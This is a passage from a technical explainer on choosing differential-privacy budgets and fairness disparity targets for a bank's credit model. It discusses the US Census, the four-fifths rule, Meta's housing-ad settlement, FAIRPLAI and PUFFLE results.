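- "Best" has to mean the highest value of one score, so the bank must decide beforehand how to combine accuracy and disparity.

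Calculating that score on the training records also uses privacy budget. If the bank sets aside other customers' records to calculate it, the bank doesn't have to split the budget between training and measurement, but it still has to add noise to protect those customers.

Some recent methods reduce the privacy budget used in searching for hyperparameters. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (2026) transfers settings from smaller trial models to the final one. The transfer uses none of the budget because it depends only on the design of the models and the privacy parameters, but any trial run on private records still counts toward the budget.

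*Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings* (2026) finds that the best learning rate for DP-SGD changes in proportion to ε, so each new budget needs a new learning-rate search. A variant that uses only the sign of each noisy gradient value can keep nearly the same learning rate across budgets. A bank comparing five budgets could then run one search instead of five.

### How much tuning leaks in practice

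Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning*, tested whether attackers can extract as much as the theory allows. They ran a complete private search many times, sometimes with one extra record in the data, and had an attacker guess each time whether the record was there. They then calculated the smallest ε consistent with the attacker's error rates. When each training run in the search had a budget of 4, the general theory gave a limit of 6.79 for the whole search.

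| Other training data | How the search chose the best model | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary images | normally | 1.91 to 2.13 |
| ordinary images | by a score the attacker controlled | 1.74 to 1.99 |
| none | by a score the attacker controlled | 4.28 to 4.68 |

With ordinary data, the whole search leaked less than the theory allows for a single run, even though the test favored the attacker, who saw every intermediate model and used an artificial record designed to be easy to detect. At a measured ε of 2.13, an attacker starting from even odds could become about 89% certain, compared with 99.9% at the theoretical limit.

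In the most extreme test, however, the search leaked more than 4, so counting only the final run is not strictly correct. These measurements are also minimums, since a better attack might extract more. The bank should therefore publish the theoretical total, and can give the measured figure separately as an estimate of current risk.

### The 2020 US Census

The 2020 US Census is a prominent public example of an organisation adjusting a privacy budget to meet stated accuracy targets. The Census Bureau was publishing population statistics rather than training a model, but it faced a similar choice.

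The first detailed release was for redrawing electoral districts, which requires counts by race for very small areas. The Bureau tested its settings on records from the 2010 census, so the tests used none of the budget for the 2020 records. Its main target applied to areas with at least 500 people, where the published share of the largest racial or ethnic group had to be within five percentage points of the counted share at least 95% of the time.

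A trial version in April 2021 had a total ε of 12.2. After complaints about its accuracy, the Bureau raised the total to 19.61 for the final release. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) gives 17.14 as the figure for the file on persons, and housing data accounted for the rest.

Some critics thought the noise made the data too inaccurate. Alabama sued to stop the Census Bureau from using differential privacy, but a federal court refused to block it. Redistricting researchers found that the trial version tended to undercount racially and politically mixed precincts. Other critics doubted that the attacks the Bureau feared were a serious threat.

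The budget can also be criticized as too loose. At ε = 17.14, an attacker's odds could grow by a factor of about 28 million, so the formal limit alone gives almost no protection. The case for the budget depends on the Bureau's own tests, in which a large ε still protected against an attack.

Later releases used more privacy budget. Desfontaines lists six, with ρ from 2.5 to 19.8. If one person's information went into all six, the total ρ would be about 55, which corresponds to an ε of roughly 106 at δ = 0.00001. The Bureau's definition compares datasets in which one record is replaced rather than removed, which makes its figures look larger than most others.

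Stating accuracy targets first and testing on older data, as the Bureau did, would work for a bank too. But the Bureau's main target protected the largest group in each area, and a bank concerned about disparity would need a target for its smallest group. The case also shows that accuracy targets can easily push ε up when it has no firm upper limit.

### Fixing the budget and recording why

The bank can avoid that by setting a maximum before it looks at accuracy.

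1. Define what the budget protects. The safest default is everything the bank holds about one customer, over a stated period that includes any retraining.
2. Decide how certain an attacker may become, both about whether someone is in the data and about whether a known customer defaulted. Convert the stricter answer into a maximum ε. *Big data, differential privacy, and national statistical organisations* (2026) suggests considering how sensitive the data are and how far the organisation trusts the people who will use the results. A bank that keeps its model in-house may reasonably accept a higher ε than one that publishes it.
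3. Divide the maximum among all the planned uses of private records. With a total of 4, the bank might reserve 0.5 for measuring disparity. If the search can double the budget of a single run, each run can then use at most 1.75.
4. Test on public or older data whether a model with that budget is accurate enough for every group, including the smallest.
5. If it is not, check that the accounting is tight, then try a better training method or more data. If the bank still decides to raise ε, the people responsible should approve the new attacker certainty as well as the new number.
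6. Record ε, δ, what the budget protects, the accounting and sampling methods, and every run and measurement on private records. Include the budgets the bank rejected and the reasons, so that an auditor can tell whether it set the limit before or after seeing the results.

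## Choosing the disparity target

After setting its privacy budget, the bank has to decide how large a disparity it will accept. Its original classifier approves 60% of the first group and 36% of the second, a disparity of 0.24. A disparity target (α) of 0.05 would lead to different lending decisions than a target of 0.10, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either. The bank could take a number from the law or earlier research, cut its present disparity by some percentage, estimate how much harm the disparity does, or negotiate with the people affected.

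### Differences and ratios

A target of 0.05 for the difference in approval rates allows rates of 50% and 45%, and also rates of 10% and 5%. But the ratio of the lower rate to the higher one is 0.9 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, where members of one group are twice as likely to get a loan.

Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, worked out how the two measures are related:

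$$1 - \text{ratio} = \frac{\text{difference}}{\text{larger rate}}$$

The larger rate is never above 1, so the left side is always at least as big as the difference. A lender that keeps the ratio at 0.95 or higher therefore also keeps the difference at 0.05 or lower, but a difference of 0.05 or lower does not guarantee a ratio of 0.95 or higher. The table shows how much the relationship between the two measures depends on the approval rate of the better-off group.

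| Better-off group's approval rate | Difference when the ratio is 0.8 | Ratio when the difference is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.50 |

Yeh and colleagues recommend the ratio unless the application gives a reason to prefer the difference. They give the example of a model that wrongly labels 2% of Black people and 1% of white people as likely to reoffend. The difference is only one percentage point, but Black people are twice as likely to be wrongly labeled.

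The ratio depends on which outcome one counts. If approval rates are 10% and 5%, their ratio is 0.5, but the ratio of the refusal rates, 90% and 95%, is 0.95. The difference is 0.05 either way. Ratios of small rates are also unstable. If a lender approves two people out of 100 in one group and one out of 100 in the other, one more approval in the second group moves the ratio from 0.5 to 1.

For ordinary loans, the bank can reasonably set its target as a difference in approval rates, which shows how many people in every hundred the gap affects. For a product that few applicants get, it should also set a minimum ratio of approval rates.

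### The four-fifths rule

The best-known legal threshold is a ratio from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. If an employer selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate, the agencies will generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact. The bank approves 36% of the second group and 60% of the first, a ratio of 0.6. To reach 0.8 without changing the first group's approval rate, it would have to approve 48% of the second group.

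The rule is often mistaken for the legal test of discrimination, an error that *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) corrects in its title. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A ratio below 0.8 is not conclusive either. In their survey of research on discrimination, Romei and Ruggieri explain that such statistics establish only a prima facie case, which the employer can rebut with an objective justification. The guidelines cover only employment, so they do not apply to the bank's loans.

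US courts have used a statistical threshold too. In *Castaneda v. Partida*, a 1977 jury selection case, the test was whether the number selected from a group fell more than about three standard deviations below the number expected from random selection. The bank approved 552 people. Since the second group made up 20% of applicants, random selection would have given it about 110 approvals, with a standard deviation of 9.4. It got 72, about four standard deviations below the expected number.

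This test measures how sure one can be that a gap is not due to chance, rather than how large the gap is. With the same approval rates but only 100 applicants, the shortfall would be 1.3 standard deviations and the bank would pass. With a million applicants, the bank would fail by a wide margin even if its approval rates were 60% and 59%. A significance test is useful for checking whether a gap is real, but it makes a poor disparity target.

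Software tools apply the four-fifths rule well beyond hiring. IBM's *Applying fairness testing to AutoAI experiments* describes a tool that flags a model as biased if the ratio of favourable outcomes is below 0.8 or above 1.25. *fairmodels* (2021), which presents a package for detecting bias, makes 0.8 the default limit for every fairness measure but advises users to consider whether their case needs a different one.

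| Measure | First group | Second group | Ratio | At least 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 60% | 36% | 0.60 | no |
| Approval rate among people who would repay | 90% | 75% | 0.83 | yes |
| Approval rate among people who would default | 15% | 10% | 0.67 | no |
| Accuracy | 88% | 84% | 0.95 | yes |
| Error rate | 12% | 16% | 0.75 | no |

The last two rows describe the same mistakes, but one passes and the other fails. An agency's rule of thumb about selection rates has no clear meaning when applied to accuracy.

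### Disparate-impact law in the US and Europe

Under US law, a practice that looks neutral can be illegal if it disproportionately excludes one group without good reason, even if nobody meant to discriminate. Lawyers call this disparate impact. Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court accepted it for housing in 2015.

Federal enforcement has since weakened. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritise disparate-impact cases, and that November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing the doctrine from its rules for lenders. But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so private plaintiffs can still use the doctrine under employment and housing laws. States also have their own discrimination laws. A US lender in late 2026 should not treat lighter federal enforcement as permission for a larger gap.

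European law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination, but the European Union has set no strict threshold for it, according to *Bias and Discrimination in AI* (2020) and Romei and Ruggieri. Courts look at the context instead. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) cites an opinion in one case that if women made up 60% of the people affected, this would probably be "quite insufficient" to infer discrimination. But a smaller disparity can be enough if it has persisted for a long time, and the European Court of Human Rights has also set a lower standard for members of minority groups. A bank with a gap of 0.04 every year for a decade could therefore be in a weaker legal position than one with a larger gap in a single year.

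Legal systems also differ in how they measure the gap. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for loans, and a lender refuses 200 of the men and 300 of the women. Romei and Ruggieri report that UK legislation refers to the difference between the refusal rates, which is 0.10 here. The EU Court of Justice has focused more on the ratio of refusal rates, which is 1.5, and US courts mainly use the ratio of approval rates, which is 0.875. Because the approval ratio is above 0.8, the lender would meet the four-fifths rule, even though women were 50% more likely to be refused.

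The law can also restrict how the bank reaches its target. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) explains that UK law forbids treating a person less favourably because of a protected characteristic, even if the groups differ in risk. For example, insurers could use sex to set premiums until 2012, when a European Court of Justice ruling against the practice took effect. If the bank lowered its cut-off score only for women, it could reduce indirect discrimination but be sued for direct discrimination, because it would treat a man and a woman with identical scores differently.

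### Where 0.05 and 0.10 come from

Machine learning papers often treat a disparity of 0.05 or 0.10 as the limit for a fair model. Pannekoek and Spigler call these "standard thresholds", with 0.05 as the strict one and 0.10 as the lenient one. Their only support is a citation for each. For 0.05 they cite *Achieving Differential Privacy and Fairness in Logistic Regression* (Xu, Yuan and Wu, 2019), and for 0.10 they cite a 2020 paper by Briggs and Hollmén on reducing discrimination in clinical decision support. Ficiu and colleagues use the same labels and cite the same two papers.

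In the second of these papers, Xu and colleagues leave the limit open in their formula and set it to zero to simplify the discussion, so their method does not depend on 0.05. Their limit also applies to a different quantity, the covariance between the sensitive attribute and a person's distance from the decision boundary.

Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016) write in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination* that British sex discrimination legislation of 1975 set the threshold at a 5% difference, or 0.05. Xintao Wu co-wrote both this paper and the 2019 one, so the number may have spread through this shared author, but neither paper establishes this.

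The legal claim looks wrong. Section 1 of the *Sex Discrimination Act 1975*, as Parliament passed it, applies to a requirement if the proportion of women who can comply is "considerably smaller" than the proportion of men, but it gives no number. *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019) likewise finds no four-fifths rule in the UK and apparently no hard statistical goals in statute or case law.

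Courts had to decide how large a statistical difference counted as "considerably smaller", which they would not have had to do if the Act had set a threshold of 5%. Personnel Today's *Employers must ensure their employment practices can be justified following* describes one such case, in which a police officer named Chew asked to work part-time and her force refused because the hours she wanted did not fit its rotating shifts. The Employment Appeal Tribunal let the finding in her favour stand, although the proportions of men and women who could comply with the shift pattern differed by only about two percentage points.

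The labels for disparity limits also vary between papers. Pannekoek and Spigler call a limit of 0.05 "strict", while Sanchez and colleagues call it "moderate" and reserve "strict" for 0.03. Small differences in disparity can decide which models pass. In Pannekoek and Spigler's experiment, the fair-only network just failed the strict limit and the private and fair network just passed, although their disparities were less than one percentage point apart.

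Custom seems to explain many such choices. Yeh and colleagues asked five research teams why they had trained their models using differences rather than ratios. The teams had all published at FAccT, a leading fairness conference, in 2021 or 2022, and all five had used differences simply because earlier work did. This is a tiny sample of researchers, not banks or hospitals, and they were asked about the measure, not the limit. Still, the 0.05 and 0.10 limits appear to have spread in much the same way.

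A builder can report results at disparity targets of 0.05 and 0.10 so that others can compare them with published models, but meeting either target is not evidence that the remaining disparity is acceptable.

### Cutting the present gap

A target of halving the gap is easy to explain and starts from a disparity the bank has measured, but it sets looser limits for lenders with worse records. A lender with a disparity of 0.24 would be allowed 0.12, while one with a disparity of 0.06 would be allowed only 0.03.

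The bank can also make the target easier by choosing a bad starting point. In Santana de Oliveira and colleagues' experiments on the Adult data, the largest gap in positive predictions was 0.28 without privacy and 0.47 with poorly tuned private training. A bank that promised a 40% cut from 0.47 would end up at 0.28, the same gap as the model trained without privacy. If the bank uses a percentage, it should measure the cut from its current decisions or from a well-tuned model, whichever has the smaller gap, and also state the resulting disparity.

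### Estimating the harm

The bank could instead work out how each possible target would affect its applicants. In the second group, 80 of 200 people would repay. If the bank keeps approving 60% of the first group, a target of 0.05 means approving at least 55% of the second, or 110 people. At least 30 of those 110 would default, which would cost the bank money and damage the borrowers' credit records.

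The bank could also meet the target by approving fewer people in the first group. Suppose it approved exactly the 80 people in the second group who would repay, or 40% of that group. It could then approve at most 45% of the first group, or 360 people, and would have to refuse at least 120 who would have repaid. Both outcomes meet the 0.05 target, so the target alone doesn't show how different they are.

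This exercise may lead the bank to change its measure as well as its target. If the main harm is that creditworthy people in the second group are refused more often, the relevant gap is between the two groups' approval rates among people who would repay, 90% and 75%. The bank could close it by approving 12 more creditworthy people in the second group. But if past discrimination affected who can repay, the case for limiting overall disparity is stronger.

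Estimates like these need repayment outcomes, which a real lender doesn't have for the people it refuses. Medicine has a similar problem. *Fairness metrics in clinical predictive AI* (2025) reviewed 41 studies and found 62 fairness measures. Eighteen were developed specifically for healthcare, and only one of those measured clinical utility, meaning whether using the model does patients more good than harm. A hospital that wants to base its target on harm will usually have to make its own estimate.

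### A negotiated target at Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has worked under numerical limits that it negotiated with the US government. In June 2022, the Justice Department sued the company, alleging that its system for choosing which users see housing adverts discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. They settled at once, and Meta agreed to build what it called the Variance Reduction System.

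For each advert, the system compares everyone who fits the advertiser's chosen criteria with the people who saw the advert. If women are 50% of the first group and 42% of the second, the variance for sex is 8%. When the makeup of the two groups diverges, the system changes the advert's chances in the auctions that decide who sees it.

Meta estimated the racial make-up of an audience from surnames and postcodes rather than asking users for their race. It added differentially private noise to the totals to hide each individual's estimated race from the system. Differential privacy was therefore applied to the measurement of disparity, which is a narrower use than training a whole model privately.

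In January 2023, the two sides agreed on targets for the end of that year.

| Characteristic | Largest variance | Share of housing adverts that had to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10% | 91.7% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 10% | 81.0% |

Each target has two parts, a limit for a single advert and a share of adverts that must stay within it. This makes sense when a company runs many small campaigns, because chance alone will push some of them over any limit. However, under the target for race, nearly one advert in five could exceed the limit by any amount. Figures as precise as 91.7% also look more like a forecast of what the system could achieve than a judgement about how much disparity is tolerable.

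The limit applies to a difference, so it gives a small group weak protection. If Black users made up 10% of the eligible audience and none of the people who saw the advert, the variance could still be 10%, and the advert would pass. It would fail a test that required a minimum ratio.

An outside firm, Guidehouse, was responsible for checking Meta's compliance, and the settlement was due to run until June 27, 2026. A target like this binds a company only while the agreement lasts, so anyone negotiating one should decide in advance what will replace it.

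### Putting the choice to the people responsible

Most builders are not negotiating with a government, so they need another way to involve people who are not engineers. FAIRPLAI, a framework that Sanchez and colleagues published in November 2025, turns the choice into a written policy record. The bank's record might look like this.

- Fairness measure: demographic parity, for men and women
- Largest disparity: 0.05
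- Privacy budget: ε = 1
- Lowest accuracy: 80%
- Priority: meet the limits first, then maximise accuracy

The software discards every model on the frontier that breaks the fairness or privacy limit, looks for the most accurate of the rest, and presents the candidates in plain language. It then stores a record of the chosen model, the alternatives and the reasons for the choice. Keeping such a record is good practice whatever software the bank uses, because an auditor can see who accepted which limit and why.

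People who do not want to give numbers can use words, which FAIRPLAI converts.

| Fairness label | Disparity | Privacy label | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | up to 0.03 | Very strong | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Moderate | up to 0.05 | Strong | above 0.5 and below 1 |
| Lenient | up to 0.10 | Moderate | above 1 and below 3 |

These labels make it hard to see what a manager is choosing. A manager who asks for "moderate" fairness has accepted a gap of five percentage points, perhaps without knowing it. "Moderate" privacy includes budgets just below 3, at which an attacker who starts at even odds could become about 95% certain that someone's record was in the data. A budget of exactly ε = 1, which Sanchez and colleagues use in their main test, falls between two labels.

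The plain-language explanations have similar problems. FAIRPLAI describes ε = 1 as meaning that an observer "cannot confidently tell" whether anyone's data was used in training. At that budget, the same attacker could still become 73% certain, which may be more than many customers would expect from that wording. FAIRPLAI describes a disparity limit of 0.05 as meaning that approval rates "will differ by no more than five percentage points", but the selected model missed this target on two of the five test datasets, with disparities of 0.06 and 0.07.

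Sanchez and colleagues tested the translations in both directions. The software turned a plain-language request into the intended record 86% of the time, and participants picked the right explanation for a record 91% of the time. But the requests used the framework's own vocabulary, and participants only had to choose among prepared explanations. The test shows that people can match the wording to the settings. It does not show whether they understand what the settings would mean for applicants.

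The reported success in meeting the limits also warrants caution. On the Adult data at ε = 1, the selected model had a disparity of 0.04 and an accuracy of 82%. Elsewhere in the paper, private models on Adult reach only 54% to 68% accuracy, and models that are both private and fair reach 51%. The paper does not reconcile these figures.

### Why ε and the target belong together

A policy record can also contain limits that no model can meet. On Compas, the re-arrest dataset, the private models of Sanchez and colleagues had an average disparity of 0.24 at ε = 0.1 and 0.07 at ε = 10. If a committee chose ε = 0.1 in one meeting and a disparity of 0.10 in the next, each decision might look sensible, but the models at that ε averaged more than twice that disparity. A fairness method might reduce the disparity to 0.10, but the committee would have to train models at ε = 0.1 to find out.

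The effect of privacy on disparity can vary by dataset. As ε rose from 0.1 to 10, weakening privacy, disparity fell from 0.10 to 0.02 on a dataset of student grades, stayed between 0.16 and 0.22 on Adult, and moved up and down on data from an AIDS drug trial.

The bank should therefore choose a disparity target that its frontier shows is achievable at the privacy budget it has already fixed. If no model at that budget meets both the target and the accuracy floor, the people responsible have to decide openly which limit to loosen, or whether to use a model at all.

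### When a regulator goes first

A builder left to choose its own limits has an obvious interest in loose ones. Yaghini, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, modelled this as a repeated game between a company that wants accuracy, a fairness regulator and a privacy regulator. Each regulator sets a limit and fines the company in proportion to any excess, so the company tries to minimise

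$$\text{error} + \lambda_{\text{fair}}\,C_{\text{fair}}\max(0,\hat{\gamma}-\gamma) + \lambda_{\text{priv}}\,C_{\text{priv}}\max(0,\hat{\varepsilon}-\varepsilon)$$

Here γ and ε are the limits, and the same symbols with hats are the regulators' estimates for the finished model. Each C sets the size of a fine, and each λ converts that fine into an equivalent loss of accuracy. (These λs describe how much the company minds being fined, unlike the penalty weight used in training.)

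For two sets of face photographs, the researchers estimated λ at 0.3 for fairness and 0.01 for privacy. With C = 1, exceeding the disparity limit by 0.10 would hurt the company as much as losing three points of accuracy, and exceeding the privacy limit by 4 would hurt as much as losing four points. A company that could gain more than this by breaking a limit would pay the fine. If the fines are too high, the company may not offer the model at all.

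When the regulators announced limits but no fines, the simulated companies at first complied and later broke at least one limit. This happened with both training methods and on all the datasets tested. With fines, the outcome depended on whether the company or the regulators moved first. The table compares the two orders for FairPATE, the private voting method that withholds unfair answers.

| Outcome | Change when the regulators move first |
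|---|---|
| Privacy budget (ε) | 4 lower |
| Disparity | 0.02 lower |
| Accuracy | 5 percentage points lower |
| Coverage | 5 percentage points lower |

Yaghini and colleagues conclude that regulators should take the initiative. Their results support this much better for privacy than for fairness, because a disparity reduction of 0.02 is small compared with the loss of accuracy and coverage. The advantage of taking the initiative is also partly built into the game, because whoever moves first picks their preferred point on the frontier.

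A further difficulty is that a real regulator can measure a finished model's disparity but not its ε. The regulators in the simulation avoid this problem by training models on similar data. A real regulator would need access to a company's training records before it could fine the company for exceeding a privacy limit.

The bank can use this idea without waiting for a regulator, by having its board or an outside panel set the target before the engineers propose a model. The discussion then starts from what applicants are owed. If the engineers go first, it starts from their most accurate model, and everyone else has to argue for giving up some of its accuracy.

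### Does a target permit discrimination?

Any target above zero can be criticized for permitting discrimination up to that level. Some legal proposals would come close to this. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) suggests writing a numerical margin into the EU's AI Act. If a developer stayed within the margin, the law would presume compliance, and a person who suffered discrimination would have to prove it. Outside the margin, the law would presume discrimination. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 without such a margin.

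The proposal would give developers certainty and might prevent some discrimination before it happens. But it would shift the burden of proof onto applicants, who are least able to examine the model because each sees only their own refusal, while the developer has the data on everyone.

Optimisation strengthens the objection, because a limit intended as a maximum can easily become the level that every model ends up at. In the regulation game, the fine is zero anywhere below the limit, so the company gains nothing by reducing disparity from 0.05 to 0.02. FAIRPLAI's selection rule has the same effect, because it picks the most accurate model that meets the limits. It would choose a model with 84.1% accuracy and a disparity of 0.049 over one with 84.0% accuracy and a disparity of 0.02.

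One reply is that a model can have a disparity even when nobody sets a target. The bank's original classifier had a gap of 0.24 that nobody had approved, and a written limit at least gives critics a specific number to dispute. Setting the limit at exactly zero would not solve the problem either, because a useful private model cannot guarantee zero disparity.

The better reply is to keep the target from becoming a safe harbour. The four-fifths rule, despite its faults, leaves room to challenge gaps smaller than its threshold, and European courts can consider how long a gap has lasted. The bank can adopt a similar policy. It could require the model with the lowest disparity among those within half a percentage point of the best accuracy, even if others also meet the target. It could also require a written explanation for any remaining gap, and lower the target whenever a new model achieves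 a smaller one.

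## Training a model to a disparity target fixed in advance

Suppose the bank has chosen a disparity target of 0.06. A fixed penalty weight λ is a poor way to reach it, because λ only sets how much disparity counts relative to errors, and nobody can work out the final disparity from it. The same λ might leave a disparity of 0.15 on one dataset and 0.01 on another.

Alternatively, the bank can set a disparity target of 0.06 and let the training procedure adjust λ. The procedure measures disparity during training, raising λ when the gap is wider than the target and lowering it when the gap is narrower.

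### Why the penalty weight is hard to set

In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) compared the two approaches on a simple classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or lower, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or higher. They then updated λ automatically during training, using the same 20 numbers as step sizes, and 15 of them reached 70%. Accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a fixed weight that worked, but each extra try requires a full training run and uses more of the bank's privacy budget.

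Sometimes no fixed λ works. Here are three invented models for the bank, with the total that training would minimise (the error plus λ times the disparity) at two values of λ.

| Model | Error | Disparity | Total at λ = 0.2 | Total at λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13% | 0.24 | 0.178 | 0.202 |
| B | 18% | 0.10 | 0.200 | 0.210 |
| C | 19% | 0.02 | 0.194 | 0.196 |

Model A has the lowest total when λ is below about 0.27, and model C does when λ is above that. Model B never has the lowest total, although it is the most accurate model that meets a target of 0.10. The frontiers of neural networks can have this shape, and the bank can't easily find out in advance whether its own does.

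Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a fixed penalty makes builders less accountable. An engineer who lowers the penalty weight λ to gain some accuracy appears to be doing routine tuning, even if the disparity doubles as a result. Raising a written target from 0.06 to 0.12 is much harder to overlook. They accept that a penalty is the better choice for a soft preference, such as when a bank wants to discourage disparity but has no limit it would enforce.

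### How PUFFLE adjusts λ

Much of the research on stated targets comes from federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without pooling their records. A central server sends the current model to some of the participants, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own records and sends back the result. The server averages the results and starts another round. Ten banks could train a shared loan model this way without seeing each other's files, although the models they exchange can still leak information about customers.

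Corbucci, Heikkilä and colleagues (2024), in *PUFFLE*, introduced a federated method that combines DP-SGD with a disparity target. Each client repeats these steps.

1. Draw a random batch of records and measure the disparity of the model's predictions on it.
2. For each record, compute one gradient that would reduce the prediction error and another that would reduce the disparity.
3. Mix the two gradients, giving the first a weight of 1 − λ and the second a weight of λ.
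4. Clip the mixed gradients, add noise and update the model, as in ordinary DP-SGD.
5. Add noise to the measured disparity, then use this noisy reading to update λ.

In PUFFLE, λ stays between 0 and 1. At 0 the client ignores disparity, and at 1 it ignores prediction errors. The update in step 5 uses a running quantity called the velocity, v:

$$v \leftarrow m\,v + (\alpha - \text{noisy disparity}), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \lambda - \rho\,v$$

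Here α is the disparity target, ρ is the step size, and m is the momentum, which sets how much of the old velocity carries over. If an update would take λ outside the range from 0 to 1, the client sets it to the nearer end.

Suppose the target is 0.06, the measured disparity is 0.16, the velocity starts at 0 and the step size is 1. Ignoring noise, the new velocity is 0.06 − 0.16 = −0.10, so λ rises by 0.10, for example from 0.30 to 0.40. Training on the next batch therefore puts more weight on reducing the disparity.

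The noise can still be large, because PUFFLE scales it to the most that one record could in principle change a batch's disparity, which is 1. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, a reading like the one above would push λ the wrong way 42% of the time. The velocity reduces the effect of the noise by averaging over several readings.

At the start of each round after the first, a client sets λ to 0 if the model meets the target on the client's records and to 1 if it does not. A client with a disparity of 0.061 therefore begins the round by training only for fairness, as does a client with a disparity of 0.30.

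Some clients may have records from only one group, so they cannot measure a gap. To help them, every client sends the server noisy counts of its positive predictions for each group. The server combines these counts into overall rates, which clients can use for any group missing from their own records. PUFFLE therefore needs no public dataset, unlike FairDP-SGD, which inspired it.

### The privacy budget and the tuning rule

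PUFFLE uses private records in three ways, so its privacy budget has three parts:

$$\varepsilon = \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \varepsilon_3$$

The first part of the privacy budget covers the noisy gradients, the second part (ε₂) covers the disparity measurements used to adjust λ, and the third covers the group counts. With a total budget of 5, a bank might use 4 for the gradients and 0.5 for each of the other two parts. If λ is fixed, there are no disparity measurements to protect, so the bank could add ε₂ to the gradients' share.

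This sum leaves out the search for good settings, which also uses private records. It may also understate the privacy loss from training. DP-SGD's privacy guarantee normally requires each record's gradient to depend only on that record, but disparity depends on the whole batch. If a batch contains ten people from the second group, each of them accounts for a tenth of that group's approval rate. Adding an eleventh person would change each share to an eleventh, and so change all their gradients. Yaghini, Menart and colleagues (2025), in *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning*, treat this as the main obstacle to training privately with limits on disparity. Corbucci and colleagues apply the standard DP-SGD accounting without correcting for this, so the true ε may be higher than they report.

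They choose the remaining settings, including the momentum and step size, with a guided search that gives each candidate a score:

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases}\text{validation accuracy} & \text{if validation disparity} \le \alpha\\ -\infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With a target of 0.06, the search would reject a model with 85% accuracy and a disparity of 0.061 in favour of one with 65% accuracy and a disparity of 0.059. This makes the target a strict limit during the search, but small measurement errors near it can decide which model the search selects. The rule also applies to models with a fixed λ, where λ is one more setting to search over.

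### What the targets cost on CelebA

Corbucci and colleagues ran their main test on CelebA, the set of celebrity photographs, which they divided among 150 simulated clients. The model predicted whether a person was smiling, and they measured disparity between men and women. To make the task harder, they removed some of one group's photographs from half of the clients. Without privacy or fairness measures, the model was 90.8% accurate and had a disparity of 0.17. Adding privacy at ε = 5 lowered accuracy to 87.4% and disparity to 0.151.

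They then trained models at ε = 5 to cut the original disparity by 25%, 50% and 75%. The paper summarizes the accuracy lost and also gives full results averaged over five runs.

| Cut | Target | λ | Accuracy lost (summary) | Accuracy (full results) | Disparity reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.12 | self-adjusting | 8% | 81.5% | 0.103 |
| 25% | 0.12 | fixed | 6% | 83.0% | 0.118 |
| 50% | 0.09 | self-adjusting | 9% | 80.7% | 0.085 |
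| 50% | 0.09 | fixed | 13% | 77.4% | 0.102 |
| 75% | 0.04 | self-adjusting | 17% | 68.3% | 0.040 |
| 75% | 0.04 | fixed | 11% | 77.5% | 0.040 |

The summary makes most of the accuracy losses look smaller than they were, so it is safer to rely on the full results. With a self-adjusting λ, the 75% cut in disparity lowered accuracy from 90.8% to 68.3%, a loss of 22.5 percentage points, or about a quarter of the original accuracy.

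With a self-adjusting λ, the accuracy loss grows as the disparity target gets tighter, as expected. With a fixed λ, the summary shows a larger accuracy loss for the 50% cut in disparity (a target of 0.09) than for the 75% cut (a target of 0.04). That cannot be true of the best achievable models, because any model with a disparity of 0.04 also meets the 0.09 target. The search for the 0.09 target must have ended on poor settings. The resulting model missed its target and was no more accurate than the model trained to 0.04.

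The results at ε = 8 also suggest that the searches were unreliable. A larger privacy budget cannot make the best achievable model worse, yet with a fixed λ and a target of 0.12, accuracy was only 68.6% at ε = 8, compared with 83.0% under the stricter budget of ε = 5.

A builder can correct for some of this by pooling the results. For each target, the next table shows the most accurate model at ε = 5 that met the target, even if Corbucci and colleagues trained that model for a different one.

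| Target | Best accuracy | Disparity reached | Original target of that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 83.9% | 0.107 | 0.15 |
| 0.12 | 83.9% | 0.107 | 0.15 |
| 0.09 | 80.7% | 0.085 | 0.09 |
| 0.06 | 77.5% | 0.040 | 0.04 |
| 0.04 | 77.5% | 0.040 | 0.04 |

With pooling, accuracy never rises as the disparity target tightens. Pooling helps most at a target of 0.06, where the fixed-λ model trained for that target was only 63.5% accurate. Picking the best models by their test results slightly overstates their accuracy, so a bank should do the pooling on validation data.

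### The same cut on other datasets

Corbucci and colleagues also used two sets of census and survey records to predict whether a person had a high income. The Dutch data contain about 60,000 records, again divided among 150 clients. ACS Income contains 1.66 million American records, with each state and Puerto Rico as a client. The table shows the strictest target on each dataset, with λ fixed.

| Dataset | ε | Disparity before | Disparity after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
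|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 5 | 0.170 | 0.040 | 90.8% | 77.5% |
| Dutch | 1 | 0.246 | 0.058 | 81.0% | 66.1% |
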